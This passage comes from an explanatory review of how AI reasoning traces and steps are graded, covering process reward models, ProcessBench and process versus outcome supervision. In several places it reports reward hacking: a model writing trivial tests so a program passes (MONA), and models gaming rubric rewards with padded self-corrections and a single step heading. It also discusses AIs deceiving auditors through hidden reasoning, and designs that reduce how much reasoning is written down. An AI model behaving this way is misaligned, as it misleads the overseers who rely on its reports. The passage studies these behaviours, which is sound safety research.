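The network's design may also affect how much of the reasoning is written down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. They explain that this design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until no one could follow a model's reasoning.

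It is hard to tell how far this has gone because developers measure faithfulness in different ways. Davies and Bearman recommend publishing a set of tests that includes hints, changes to the trace and rewording, before and after the later stages of training. They found that none of the three leading developers reports the full set. Without it, a lower score on a single test could mean that a model leaves more out of its traces, that it relies on them less, or that the questions have become easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

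## What is one reasoning step, and what makes a step good?

Even a perfectly faithful trace needs a marking scheme. Most graders divide the trace into steps and score each one. Somebody has to decide where each step ends and what kind of step it is, and these decisions affect the score. Scoring individual steps therefore may not avoid the generality problem, even though single steps recur much more often than whole traces.

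Suppose a model has to work out 16/64 + 1/2. It writes that striking out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, that 1/2 is 2/4, and that the sum is 3/4. A marker who takes only "16/64 = 1/4" as the first step can check it with a calculator and pass it, but a marker who includes the reason, "strike out the sixes", will fail it. Both descriptions of the step are accurate, but the verdicts differ because striking out a shared digit rarely gives the right answer, even though 16/64 does equal 1/4.

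### Where does one step end?

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to split it at line breaks. But Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that how often a model starts a new line depends heavily on its training examples. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve models. Some solutions had a blank line after almost every remark, while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. The researchers removed all the breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. This made the steps more even, but what counts as a complete step now depends on that model.

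Sentences are also easy to find, but one sentence can contain two inferences or none. *StepWiser* (2025) instead groups the text into coherent chunks. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model to put a numbered heading above each step. The grader then doesn't have to divide the text, but how much reasoning goes under one heading depends on the model.

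One could also cut the trace wherever the model assigned similar probabilities to several continuations. For example, a model might give similar probabilities to simplifying 16/64 and converting it to a decimal, then give high probability to each part of the calculation it chose. These cuts would mark decisions, but a mistake that the model gave high probability would fall in the middle of a step. The same text could also have different steps if a second model supplied the probabilities.

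The most natural unit for judging logic is a single inference together with its premises. In the example trace, the sum 3/4 depends only on the values 1/4 and 2/4, so a grader can accept the addition while rejecting how the model got 1/4. But models seldom list their premises, so the grader has to work out what each line relies on. A formal proof, which a computer can check, removes this difficulty because the proof language fixes which moves are allowed. Even in a formal proof, one command can apply a single rule or carry out a long calculation, so the number of steps depends on the commands available.

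The division matters most when the grader combines the step scores into one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, multiply them. If every step scores 0.98, a solution in ten steps gets

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

and the same text cut into twenty steps gets

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Splitting each step in two doesn't change the reasoning. If the scores were accurate probabilities, each half of a step scored 0.98 would get about 0.99, and the product of all the scores would stay about the same. But a grader that gives 0.98 to anything that looks fine will produce a lower product when the same reasoning is divided into more steps.

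Other ways of combining step scores have different faults. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest step score, while *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses the average to choose between solutions. If one step scores 0.2 and four others score 1, the average is 0.84, and adding five trivial steps that score 1 raises it to 0.92. Padding doesn't change the lowest score, but a solution with one doubtful step gets the same score as a solution with ten equally doubtful steps.

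### What should a step's score measure?

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers use into four groups:

- **Groundedness** is agreement with the question and any information supplied with it. A model that misreads 64 as 84 fails here even if it then divides correctly.
- **Validity** is freedom from errors of inference or calculation.
- **Coherence** requires earlier steps to have supplied what the step needs. "Now add 42" is incoherent if nothing explains where the 42 came from.
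- **Utility** is the step's contribution to reaching the right answer.

Validity has the simplest formula:

valid(s) = 1 if the premises of s entail s, and 0 otherwise.

Some researchers ask only that a step not contradict earlier ones, and for mathematics many ask only whether it is correct. A grader who checks only for entailment would pass a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, because the rules of arithmetic entail that the two fractions are equal, whatever the model wrote before. Lee and Hockenmaier accept a similar consequence. They say that if someone deletes a line from a sound trace, the next line stays valid because a reader could still deduce it, and only coherence suffers. To mark the striking out wrong, a grader has to examine the rule behind it, which falsely holds that striking out a shared digit leaves a fraction's value unchanged. If the model hadn't mentioned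 striking out the digits, the grader would have had to guess the rule.

Coherence involves judgment too, because every trace leaves something out. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement that a part of something is present in that thing. One set of annotations counts this statement as a necessary step in an explanation, and another counts it as unnecessary.

### Scoring a step by what can follow it

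Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, a definition they adapted from search methods for games. Starting from the end of the step, a model they call the completer writes N rollouts. There are two ways to turn these into a label:

soft(s) = (number of rollouts with the right answer) / N

hard(s) = 1 if at least one rollout has the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

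If three of eight rollouts from a step reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1. Labeling steps this way is much cheaper than paying people to read and mark them, and it became a common way to produce training data for process reward models.

Hard labels get more lenient as N, the number of rollouts, grows. If the completer recovers from a wrong step in 20% of rollouts, the step has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting a good label with four rollouts and an 83% chance with eight. A check by Wang and colleagues, who marked 160 steps of school-level problems by hand, is consistent with this. With their largest completer, hard labels matched the human marks 86% of the time at four rollouts and less often with more.

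The label also depends on which model completes the solution, because a strong completer can reach the right answer after a bad step and a weak one can miss it after a good step. In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger completers gave better labels, and a completer gave markedly worse labels if it hadn't been trained on the questions used in the test. A rollout score therefore reflects both the step and the completer, much as Astra's game scores reflected both the model and its harness.

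Rollouts cost less than paying people but still take a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut that repeatedly halves a solution with a wrong answer to find the first bad step. With eight rollouts at each point, scoring every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 rollouts, while halving checks only four points and takes 32. The shortcut assumes that the chance of success doesn't recover after the first bad step, which isn't true for models that notice and correct their own mistakes.

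### Progress and relevance

A step can inherit a high rollout score from the steps before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score the change that a step brings about. If Q is the probability that rollouts from a given point end correctly, then

progress(sₜ) = Q(s₁ … sₜ) − Q(s₁ … sₜ₋₁).

Suppose the latest step in one partial solution lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, while the latest step in another raises it from 30% to 50%. A grader based only on Q scores the first higher, even though its latest step made success less likely.

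Setlur and colleagues estimate Q with a model called the prover, which need not be the model whose steps they score. Every step makes close to zero progress if the prover is very strong, because it succeeds from almost any point in the reasoning, or very weak, because it fails from almost any point. A useful prover succeeds after some of the model's steps and fails after others, and it can be weaker than the model itself. Whether a step makes progress therefore depends on the prover. For example, a reminder of how to find a common denominator may help a weak prover a lot but a strong one not at all.

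They also reject the common view that step scores should mainly measure mathematical correctness. A model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it finds a solution, and scores that punish these steps could stop it from exploring. This is a sensible argument about how to get more right answers out of a model, but it gives no reason to pass a wrong step when the aim is to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

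Progress has one attractive property for anyone worried about how to divide a trace. When one adds up the progress of all the steps, the values in the middle cancel:

total progress = Q(whole trace) − Q(question alone).

Splitting the trace into smaller steps changes the individual scores but not the total. The drawback is that all finished traces with the right answer to a given question have the same total, however good or bad their steps are, because Q is 1 for each of them.

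A grader may also want to penalise padding. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a step as redundant if removing it doesn't affect the reasoning, and irrelevant if it has nothing to do with the question. One way to measure what a step adds is to train one model to predict the answer a from the question q and the step s, and a second to predict it from the question alone:

information(s) = log P₁(a | q, s) − log P₂(a | q).

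If the step raises the probability of the right answer from 40% to 80%, it adds log₂ 2, or one bit. Like the resampling test for the causal importance of sentences, this measure can undervalue a useful step. A line that checks the result by multiplying back adds no bits when the result is already right, but it is useful when the result is wrong.

### Four scores for one solution

The table below applies these measures to the solution that strikes out the sixes. The probabilities are invented for illustration and start from a 90% chance that the model answers correctly given only the question.

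| Step | Valid? | Success from here | Progress | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out the sixes in 16/64, leaving 1/4 | No | 98% | +8 points | No |
| 1/2 = 2/4 | Yes | 99% | +1 point | No |
| 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4 | Yes | 100% | +1 point | No |
| 3/4 is the same as 75% | Yes | 100% | 0 | Yes |

The only invalid step makes the most progress. Its rollouts succeed because 1/4 happens to be the right value, and the later steps don't depend on how the model got it. A grader using any of the hard label, the soft label or the progress score would rate this step as good.

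If the question had been 56/61 + 1/2, striking the shared digit would have left 5, and the rollouts would have failed unless the completer noticed the error. If rollouts succeeded exactly when striking preserves the fraction's value, the average score over the 360 fractions would be 1.1%, which is the reliability of striking as a type of step. A rollout score for one step describes a much narrower type, which covers only continuations of this exact text.

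A process reward model could still learn to score striking low, since most of the striking steps in its training data would have low labels. It would then apply a broader type than any single label does, but its developers don't choose that type. They would have to test the model on new fractions to find out whether it has learned to mark down all striking or only striking that leaves a whole number.

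### Finding the first error

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test such graders. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from four collections, ranging from GSM8K's school problems to Omni-MATH's olympiad problems. For each solution, the grader must identify the earliest step with an error or mark the solution as error-free. An error can be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification.

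The test stops at the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a model wrongly finds that x = 2 and then doubles it to get 4, the doubling could count as right, because it follows from the previous step, or as wrong, because 4 is not twice the true value of x.

People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the solutions using a reference answer. Each solution went to three people, and to a fourth and fifth if necessary, until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached agreement. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept that contained an error, the first three markers agreed on its location only 47.8% of the time. The test therefore covers the clearer cases, and graders would probably do worse on the solutions that experts couldn't agree about.

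The score is F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2EC / (E + C),

where E is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the right step, and C is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A grader that passes everything has an E of 0 and so an F1 of 0. To grade with a model that gives each step a number, one also needs a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) names the first step below 0.5 as the error. For a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, that is the third step, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would be the second.

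In 2024, process reward models usually did worse on ProcessBench than general language models that Zheng and colleagues asked to criticise each step. The table below includes some of the newer results that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026. Its last column averages F1 over all four collections.

| Grader | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, asked to judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
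| Fan and colleagues' trained grader | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, asked to judge | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, asked to judge | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Grader trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Grader trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, still ranks first. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so these figures may understate what the best graders can now do.

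Fan and colleagues trained a small grader, with four billion parameters, without using any step labels. It reasons about a solution, labels each step, and judges whether the solution succeeds overall. Training rewarded only the overall verdict, on the theory that a grader has to check the steps to get the verdict right. This worked well for some models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, verdicts improved quickly while the step labels got better at first and then worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that this model found a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong, which would let it reach the right verdict without checking the steps properly.

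Having a grader name only the first error gives little information about which kinds of error it misses. *PRMBench* (2025) tests this by sorting errors into three categories: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Lee and Hockenmaier report that these cover nine classes of error, including contradictions between steps and missing premises. Graders that were good at finding contradictions were usually also good at noticing missing premises. In a different test, on common-sense questions, skill at judging validity was only weakly related to skill at judging groundedness. A single overall score for a grader can therefore hide a weakness.

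Both tests suit short solutions better than the long traces of current models, which often try an idea, reject it and start again. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing measures give low scores to both a mistake and its correction, although a marker would want to see the correction. A test for the first error would fail a trace with a mistake in its third line even if the fourth line corrected it.

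Steps are also harder to grade when a model acts as an agent, searching the web or using other tools over many turns. On a test of this kind, Fan and colleagues' best grader found the first error in 43.7% of cases without their method and only 49.1% with it. They point out that an agent can fail because it never took a necessary action. In that case every step may be fine on its own, and no step contains the error.

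### Labels from rollouts, models and people

Zhang and colleagues examined why rollout labels did so badly on ProcessBench by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested the resulting graders on ProcessBench and also had each one choose the best of eight solutions to each problem from seven collections.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when choosing from eight |
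|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and needed the least data. Its labels covered only problems from one collection, MATH, yet it also did best on the harder olympiad problems. ProcessBench relies on human judgments of validity too, so this grader had the advantage of having learned the test's standard. But the gap on the hardest problems was too large to be explained by a difference in standards. On those problems, the rollout-trained grader found the error in 12.1% of flawed solutions and passed only 54.4% of sound ones.

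When the graders had to choose among eight solutions, their ranking reversed, although their scores were within a point of each other. Picking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three graders. This test checks only the final answer, so a grader isn't penalized for approving a right answer with faulty working. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing graders give their lowest score to the step that states the answer, which suggests that these graders largely judge outcomes even though they score each step.

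Zhang and colleagues argue that rollout labels confuse whether a step is correct with whether a solution can still succeed after it. They kept only the solutions for which rollouts and a model judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A grader trained on this data found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *SCAN* (2025) also tries to clean up rollout labels, and Fan and colleagues' version of it reached an F1 of 61.7, so noise explains part of the problem.

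However, filtering by agreement can remove examples of bad methods that happen to work, so the grader is trained on fewer of them. In the solution that strikes out the sixes, a competent judge would object to the first step, but rollouts from that step would still reach the right answer, so the filter would discard the example.

### Right answers from faulty steps

Right answers with faulty reasoning are common, at least among the models researchers have checked. Zheng and colleagues counted how many of the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer contained an error.

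| Collection | Right answers checked | With a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 500 | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions. Part of the increase could come from missing justifications, which count as errors and matter more in harder problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the Putnam problem, which gave one failed example instead of a proof, would be such an error. The markers didn't have to record the type of each error, so the published figures don't show how many were missing justifications and how many were false statements.

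These solutions come from 2024 models. Xie and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-8B, a newer but small model, with its longer reasoning mode turned off. They sampled 1,000 solutions to a set of training problems and judged each step. Of the 388 solutions with the right answer, half (194) had at least one wrong step. The error rate is lower when counted by step, since 350 of the 1,928 steps in those 388 solutions (18.2%) were wrong.

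Those two percentages describe the same solutions, but only the second depends on how one divides the solutions into steps. They also show that errors cluster. The solutions had about five steps each, so if every step had gone wrong independently 18.2% of the time, about 63% of the solutions would have contained an error. One likely reason for the clustering is that a step can count as wrong because it uses a wrong value from an earlier step.

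Xie and colleagues also report 18 solutions in which every step passed but the final answer was wrong. Correct and complete steps should lead to a right answer, so the judge probably missed something in most of these. Zheng and colleagues found such cases in ProcessBench too, fewer than 1%, and removed them. If the judge also missed errors in solutions with right answers, no wrong answer would reveal them, so the true share of faulty reasoning could be higher than half. It could also be lower if the judge objected to sound steps.

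Neither study gives a rate for the strongest current models, which make fewer mistakes on these problems and write much longer traces, so we can't assume that half of their right answers to olympiad problems rest on errors. The difference between easy and hard problems is more likely to apply to these models, because a model probably guesses more often near the limit of its ability.

### What does a formal proof check settle?

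*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers check validity mechanically where they can, instead of judging whether a trace looks plausible. For example, they can recompute the arithmetic, repeat an agent's tool calls, or have a program check a formal proof. The proof check is the strictest of these. In a language such as Lean, the program accepts a proof of a stated theorem only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results.

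Lean would reject any proof of a general rule for striking out digits, because the rule is false. Unlike a process reward model, Lean has no threshold to set, and a confident tone doesn't affect its result. It also works on problems that ask for a proof and so have no final answer to check rollouts against.

The check settles whether the formal proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the intended question. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another drops the remainder, so 16/64 and 1/5 are both 0 when written as natural-number division. A model could therefore prove that 16/64 equals 1/5, and the program would be right to accept the proof, even though the statement isn't about fractions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that automatic signals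 such as formal acceptance may still depend on rules and references that people created.

An accepted proof also doesn't show how the model found the answer. A model could get 16/64 = 1/4 by wrongly cancelling the sixes, then state the equation as a theorem about fractions and have Lean confirm it with a single arithmetic command. The proof would be valid and contain no trace of the cancelling. When the written reasoning and the formal proof differ like this, Lean has checked only the proof. In 2025, Lee and Hockenmaier knew of no attempt to evaluate ordinary reasoning traces in mathematics using a language such as Lean.

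The result depends on which process one scores. A model that guesses proofs at random and submits them until one passes is a terrible prover on its own. The model and checker together are very reliable in the reliabilist's sense, provided the formal statements are right, because they give no answer until a proof passes. A user who only needs true theorems can rely on that combination, but someone who wants to know how the model will reason without a checker must also score the failed guesses.

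## Does rewarding steps make models reason better than rewarding answers?

Developers can use a grader's scores to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding steps could discourage bad methods, such as striking out digits, and lead to more right answers, or it could just teach the model to write steps that look good to the grader.

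### Tasks without an answer key

The safety case for process supervision begins with tasks whose results nobody can check in time. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this case in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant. In their terms, a process-based system divides a task into parts that people can understand and supervise directly, while an outcome-based system adjusts all its parts together to improve the final result.

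If an AI forecasts the effects of a vaccine over 30 years, feedback on the forecast takes 30 years to arrive. People can check much sooner whether the AI found the relevant trials and read them correctly. In Stuhlmüller and Byun's example, someone wondering whether to take iron supplements searches for studies, drops the badly designed ones and summarises the rest. A supervisor can check each of these steps separately. This is close to reliabilism, since one trusts the answer because the kinds of step behind it have worked in other cases. But somebody has to know that they worked, and for 30-year forecasts there may be few cases where anyone does.

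Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that process supervision gives an AI less incentive to cheat. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable system may find it easier to manipulate the measurement, for instance by tampering with sensors, than to do the job well. If people have approved each part for the role it plays, the system doesn't need to optimize for a final measurement.

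They concede that training a whole system on its results will almost always score best on any single measure. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to ones trained this way. So their argument doesn't imply that rewarding steps will give better answers in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

### What approved steps leave hidden

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes an AI that has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks before printing each step, such as a list of existing designs and the cost of their parts. Auditors can read and approve the printed steps, but they can't see the thinking that produced them. Byrnes calls the label "process-based" "almost a shell game" for such a system. The AI could use its thinking time to work out how to deceive the auditors, and the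 printed steps might look the same.

Whether the auditors supervise a process or an outcome therefore depends on how finely we divide the work. A written reasoning trace has the same problem at a smaller scale, because the network still computes something before it writes each line. For example, the model that worked back from a user's suggestion to a "common factor" of 16 wrote a step that any auditor would approve.

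Byrnes goes on to describe a version of the idea that he learned from Holden Karnofsky, which doesn't require anyone to see the thinking:

1. The AI thinks without access to the internet or to people, then proposes a step.
2. Auditors judge some of the proposals before anyone carries them out.
3. Training uses their judgment to adjust only the thinking since the previous proposal.

Training then never rewards an action because it had good results in the world, so it can't reinforce small manipulations that happened to work. Byrnes accepts that this solves that problem. But the AI still learns to make its proposals look better than they are, and it gets practice in planning, which it could use for goals that nobody intended. His strongest objection is that an advanced AI under these restrictions might be unable to do anything significant, though he ties this to his expectation that such systems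 will learn somewhat as human brains do.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed and tested this approach at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it raises the sum of the rewards for that action and everything after it. In MONA, an action counts only for

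reward = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can take as long as necessary and consult forecasts, but mustn't look at what actually happened after the action. This excludes several automatic ways of scoring steps, apparently including rollouts.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were correct, however little they covered, and another if the program passed. Suppose the task is to simplify fractions, and the model writes tests for 2/4, 3/6 and 16/32. All three tests are correct, but the answer to each is 1/2, so a program that always prints 1/2 passes. Exploiting the reward this way takes both steps, because easy tests earn nothing extra on their own and the program would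 fail a proper set of tests.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. It received high reward in training, but its programs did badly on good held-out tests. With MONA, the reward was lower, but the programs did much better on the held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

Both methods scored both steps, so scoring steps wasn't enough to prevent the cheating. The cheating depended on whether a reward for the program could also reinforce the choice of tests. MONA removes only one reason for a model to choose easy tests. It doesn't show why the model chose its tests, so the experiment doesn't answer Byrnes's complaint about hidden thinking. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simplified causal model of training, that an agent trained with MONA gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards. The agent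 can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks from strategies people can't understand are currently limited.

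### Early evidence from mathematics

A step grader can improve results in two ways. It can choose the best of several finished solutions, which researchers call reranking, or it can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Reranking leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged, so the model can't learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. (Choosing from thousands of solutions can still favour ones that the grader overrates.)

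In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on school word problems and found that final answers were about equally accurate with either. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that outcome supervision needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while process supervision led to far fewer errors in the traces. This first comparison suggested that step rewards might improve reasoning without improving answers.

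The best-known result in favour of process supervision, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues in 2023, concerns reranking. They trained a grader to predict the marks people had given to every step of many solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over a grader trained on final answers at about 8%, and estimates that this equals the gain from training the underlying model with eight times the computing power. The model that produced the solutions didn't learn from the grader, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the same scores were used as rewards.

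Newer reranking results suggest that letting the grader reason before it judges helps a lot. Fan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem in five collections. On average, the most common answer was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the answer picked by a grader trained on cleaned-up rollout labels. A small reasoning model with no training as a grader reached 72.8%, and their own training raised that to 73.3%. No grader could have exceeded 78.1%, because the other problems had no right answer among the eight. Their grader first looked for solutions it expected to be right and then used the step scores to choose among those, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the step scores.

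### Step rewards from answer labels

In its report on R1 (2025), DeepSeek explains why it didn't use process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels don't scale. DeepSeek adds that a model will learn to exploit a trained grader, and that retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates training. It still found such graders useful for reranking and guiding search, so its position is compatible with Lightman's result.

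Ganqu Cui and colleagues proposed a way around the labelling problem in 2025, called PRIME. They train a grader only on whether whole solutions are right or wrong, but give its score a form that splits into parts:

score = β × sum over all pieces of text of log(P(piece) / P₀(piece)).

P is the probability that the grader, a language model, gives to a piece of text based on everything before it. P₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Each term in the sum is the reward for its piece. If the grader has learned to give a piece a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the piece earns β × log 2. The grader needs only answer labels, so developers can keep updating it during training, which makes it harder for the model being trained to exploit a fixed weakness.

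These rewards divide the credit for an answer more finely, but they are poor at locating mistakes. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, a grader that Cui's team trained this way on answer labels alone scored 34.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained on human step labels scored 56.5. A solution that strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and reaches 1/4 trains the grader to favour striking out digits, because the whole solution is labelled "right".

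### Is outcome supervision harder in principle?

A single score for a long solution doesn't directly identify which steps earned it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this needn't be a serious handicap. In their setting, each step has a score, and a solution's score is the sum of its step scores. Process supervision reveals every step score, while outcome supervision reveals only the sum. Their method looks for step scores whose sums best fit the data, then trains a model on those scores as if they came from process supervision.

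Suppose a solution with steps A and B gets 5 marks, one with A and C gets 4, and one with B and C gets 3. The only step scores that add up to these totals are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. With enough overlapping solutions, you can work out the step scores from the totals.

Jia and colleagues bound the error in estimating a model's average score from such data. Up to a constant, it is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

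where H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the model under evaluation takes a given step in a given situation and how often the model that produced the data took it.

Researchers had feared that the error would depend on the same ratio for whole solutions, which can be far larger. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, and the options at one step don't depend on earlier choices. If the data come from random choices and the new model always takes the first option, the ratio is 2 for every step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole solution.

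Even given the proof, process supervision could need much less data in practice. If the number of steps rises from 5 to 20 and coverage stays the same, the bound grows eightfold, and it takes 64 times as many solutions to return it to its original value. The bound is an upper limit, so the number of solutions actually needed may be lower, but Jia and colleagues explicitly set aside factors of this kind when they call the two kinds of supervision similarly difficult.

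The result also depends on which steps count as the same. For a language model, the situation before a step includes everything it has written so far. If two steps count as the same only when those situations match exactly, the last step identifies the whole solution, and the two ratios are equal. This weakens the guarantee for process supervision too, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds. Getting the smaller ratio requires choosing a process type, such as "dividing by a common factor", that groups steps from different solutions.

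Supervision of steps and supervision of answers must also reflect the same standard. A teacher who gives full marks for the answer 16/64 = 1/4 but none for striking out the sixes is using two standards. Striking out the shared digit happens to give the right answer for four fractions, so no one could infer the teacher's low mark for the method from those answers alone. The method's wrong answers for the other 356 fractions would count against it.

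Jia and colleagues also prove that, when step rewards are computed from outcomes, it is safe to reward a step by its advantage, but rewarding the expected final success itself can lead to worse behaviour. The advantage is essentially the progress score that Setlur and colleagues use.

### Rubrics for steps

If Jia and colleagues are right that any gap in practice comes mostly from the training algorithms, better algorithms should close much of it. Xie and colleagues provide some evidence for this, although they set out to show the value of step rewards. For each training problem, they had GPT-5 write several solutions, compare the right ones with the wrong ones, and produce a rubric of things to do, errors to avoid and optional extras. During training, another model matched each rubric item to a step. The step's reward depended on how it compared with the same-numbered step in other attempts,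 and was added to the reward for a right answer.

The table shows the average accuracy of two models on six mathematics tests after training with different rewards.

| Reward in training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Answers, with a standard method (GRPO) | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| Answers, with a refined method (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
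| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Answers plus rubric scores for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Step rubrics beat the refined answer-only method by 5.3 points on the smaller model and 3.5 on the larger. The refined method itself beats the standard answer-only method by 8.7 and 10.7 points, so comparing step rubrics only with the standard method would show a gain of about 14 points on either model. Part of the advantage over answer-only training could also come from the knowledge GPT-5 contributes through the rubrics. The fairest test of step-level scoring is the comparison with giving each solution a single rubric score, which it beat by 3.6 and 2.8 points.

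The smaller model gained most from step rewards on tests that take more steps, such as the AIME 2025 competition. But the larger model gained less than one point on AIME 2025 and 6.6 points on Minerva, the test with the fewest steps. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't explain when step rewards help.

The reasoning seems to have improved along with the answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model trained with step rubrics produced 14 correct solutions, and a judge model found no wrong step in any of them. The model trained with whole-solution rubrics produced 12 correct solutions, and the judge found no wrong step in 10 of them. These samples are too small to estimate the size of the difference.

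Rubrics also taught the smaller model to look careful by using more self-correction phrases. It used about one per solution before training, 15 after training with step rubrics, and 25 with whole-solution rubrics, when it often repeated the same checks without finishing. In another variant, Xie and colleagues stopped comparing each step with its counterparts in other attempts. Because the model drew its own step boundaries, it could change them to suit the reward, and it learned to put everything under a single step heading. Its average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

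### When every attempt fails

Answer rewards teach nothing when all attempts at a problem get the same score. GRPO, the standard method in the table above, samples a group of G attempts and rewards each relative to the group's average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed or all fail is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

A model that solves a problem half the time has less than a 1% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, but a model that solves it 5% of the time has a 66% chance. Hard problems therefore often give no feedback. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 41.7% of the problems in the MATH collection, and on 39.3% after one pass through the training data.

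Their method, VeriGate, uses answer rewards whenever some attempts succeed and others fail. It uses a process reward model only when every attempt fails. Each step then gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same solution. Agrawal and colleagues also tested variants, and the next table gives average scores across six tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
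|---|---|
| Answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one, answers ignored | 10.0% |
| Separate step scores, answers ignored | 21.7% |
| Step scores multiplied into one, used only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Separate step scores, used only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Multiplying the step scores and ignoring the answers sharply reduced this small model's performance. The 7-billion-parameter model was barely affected, averaging 40.9% compared with 42.0% when only answers were rewarded. Keeping the step scores separate avoided most of the small model's loss, and adding the answer check produced a gain.

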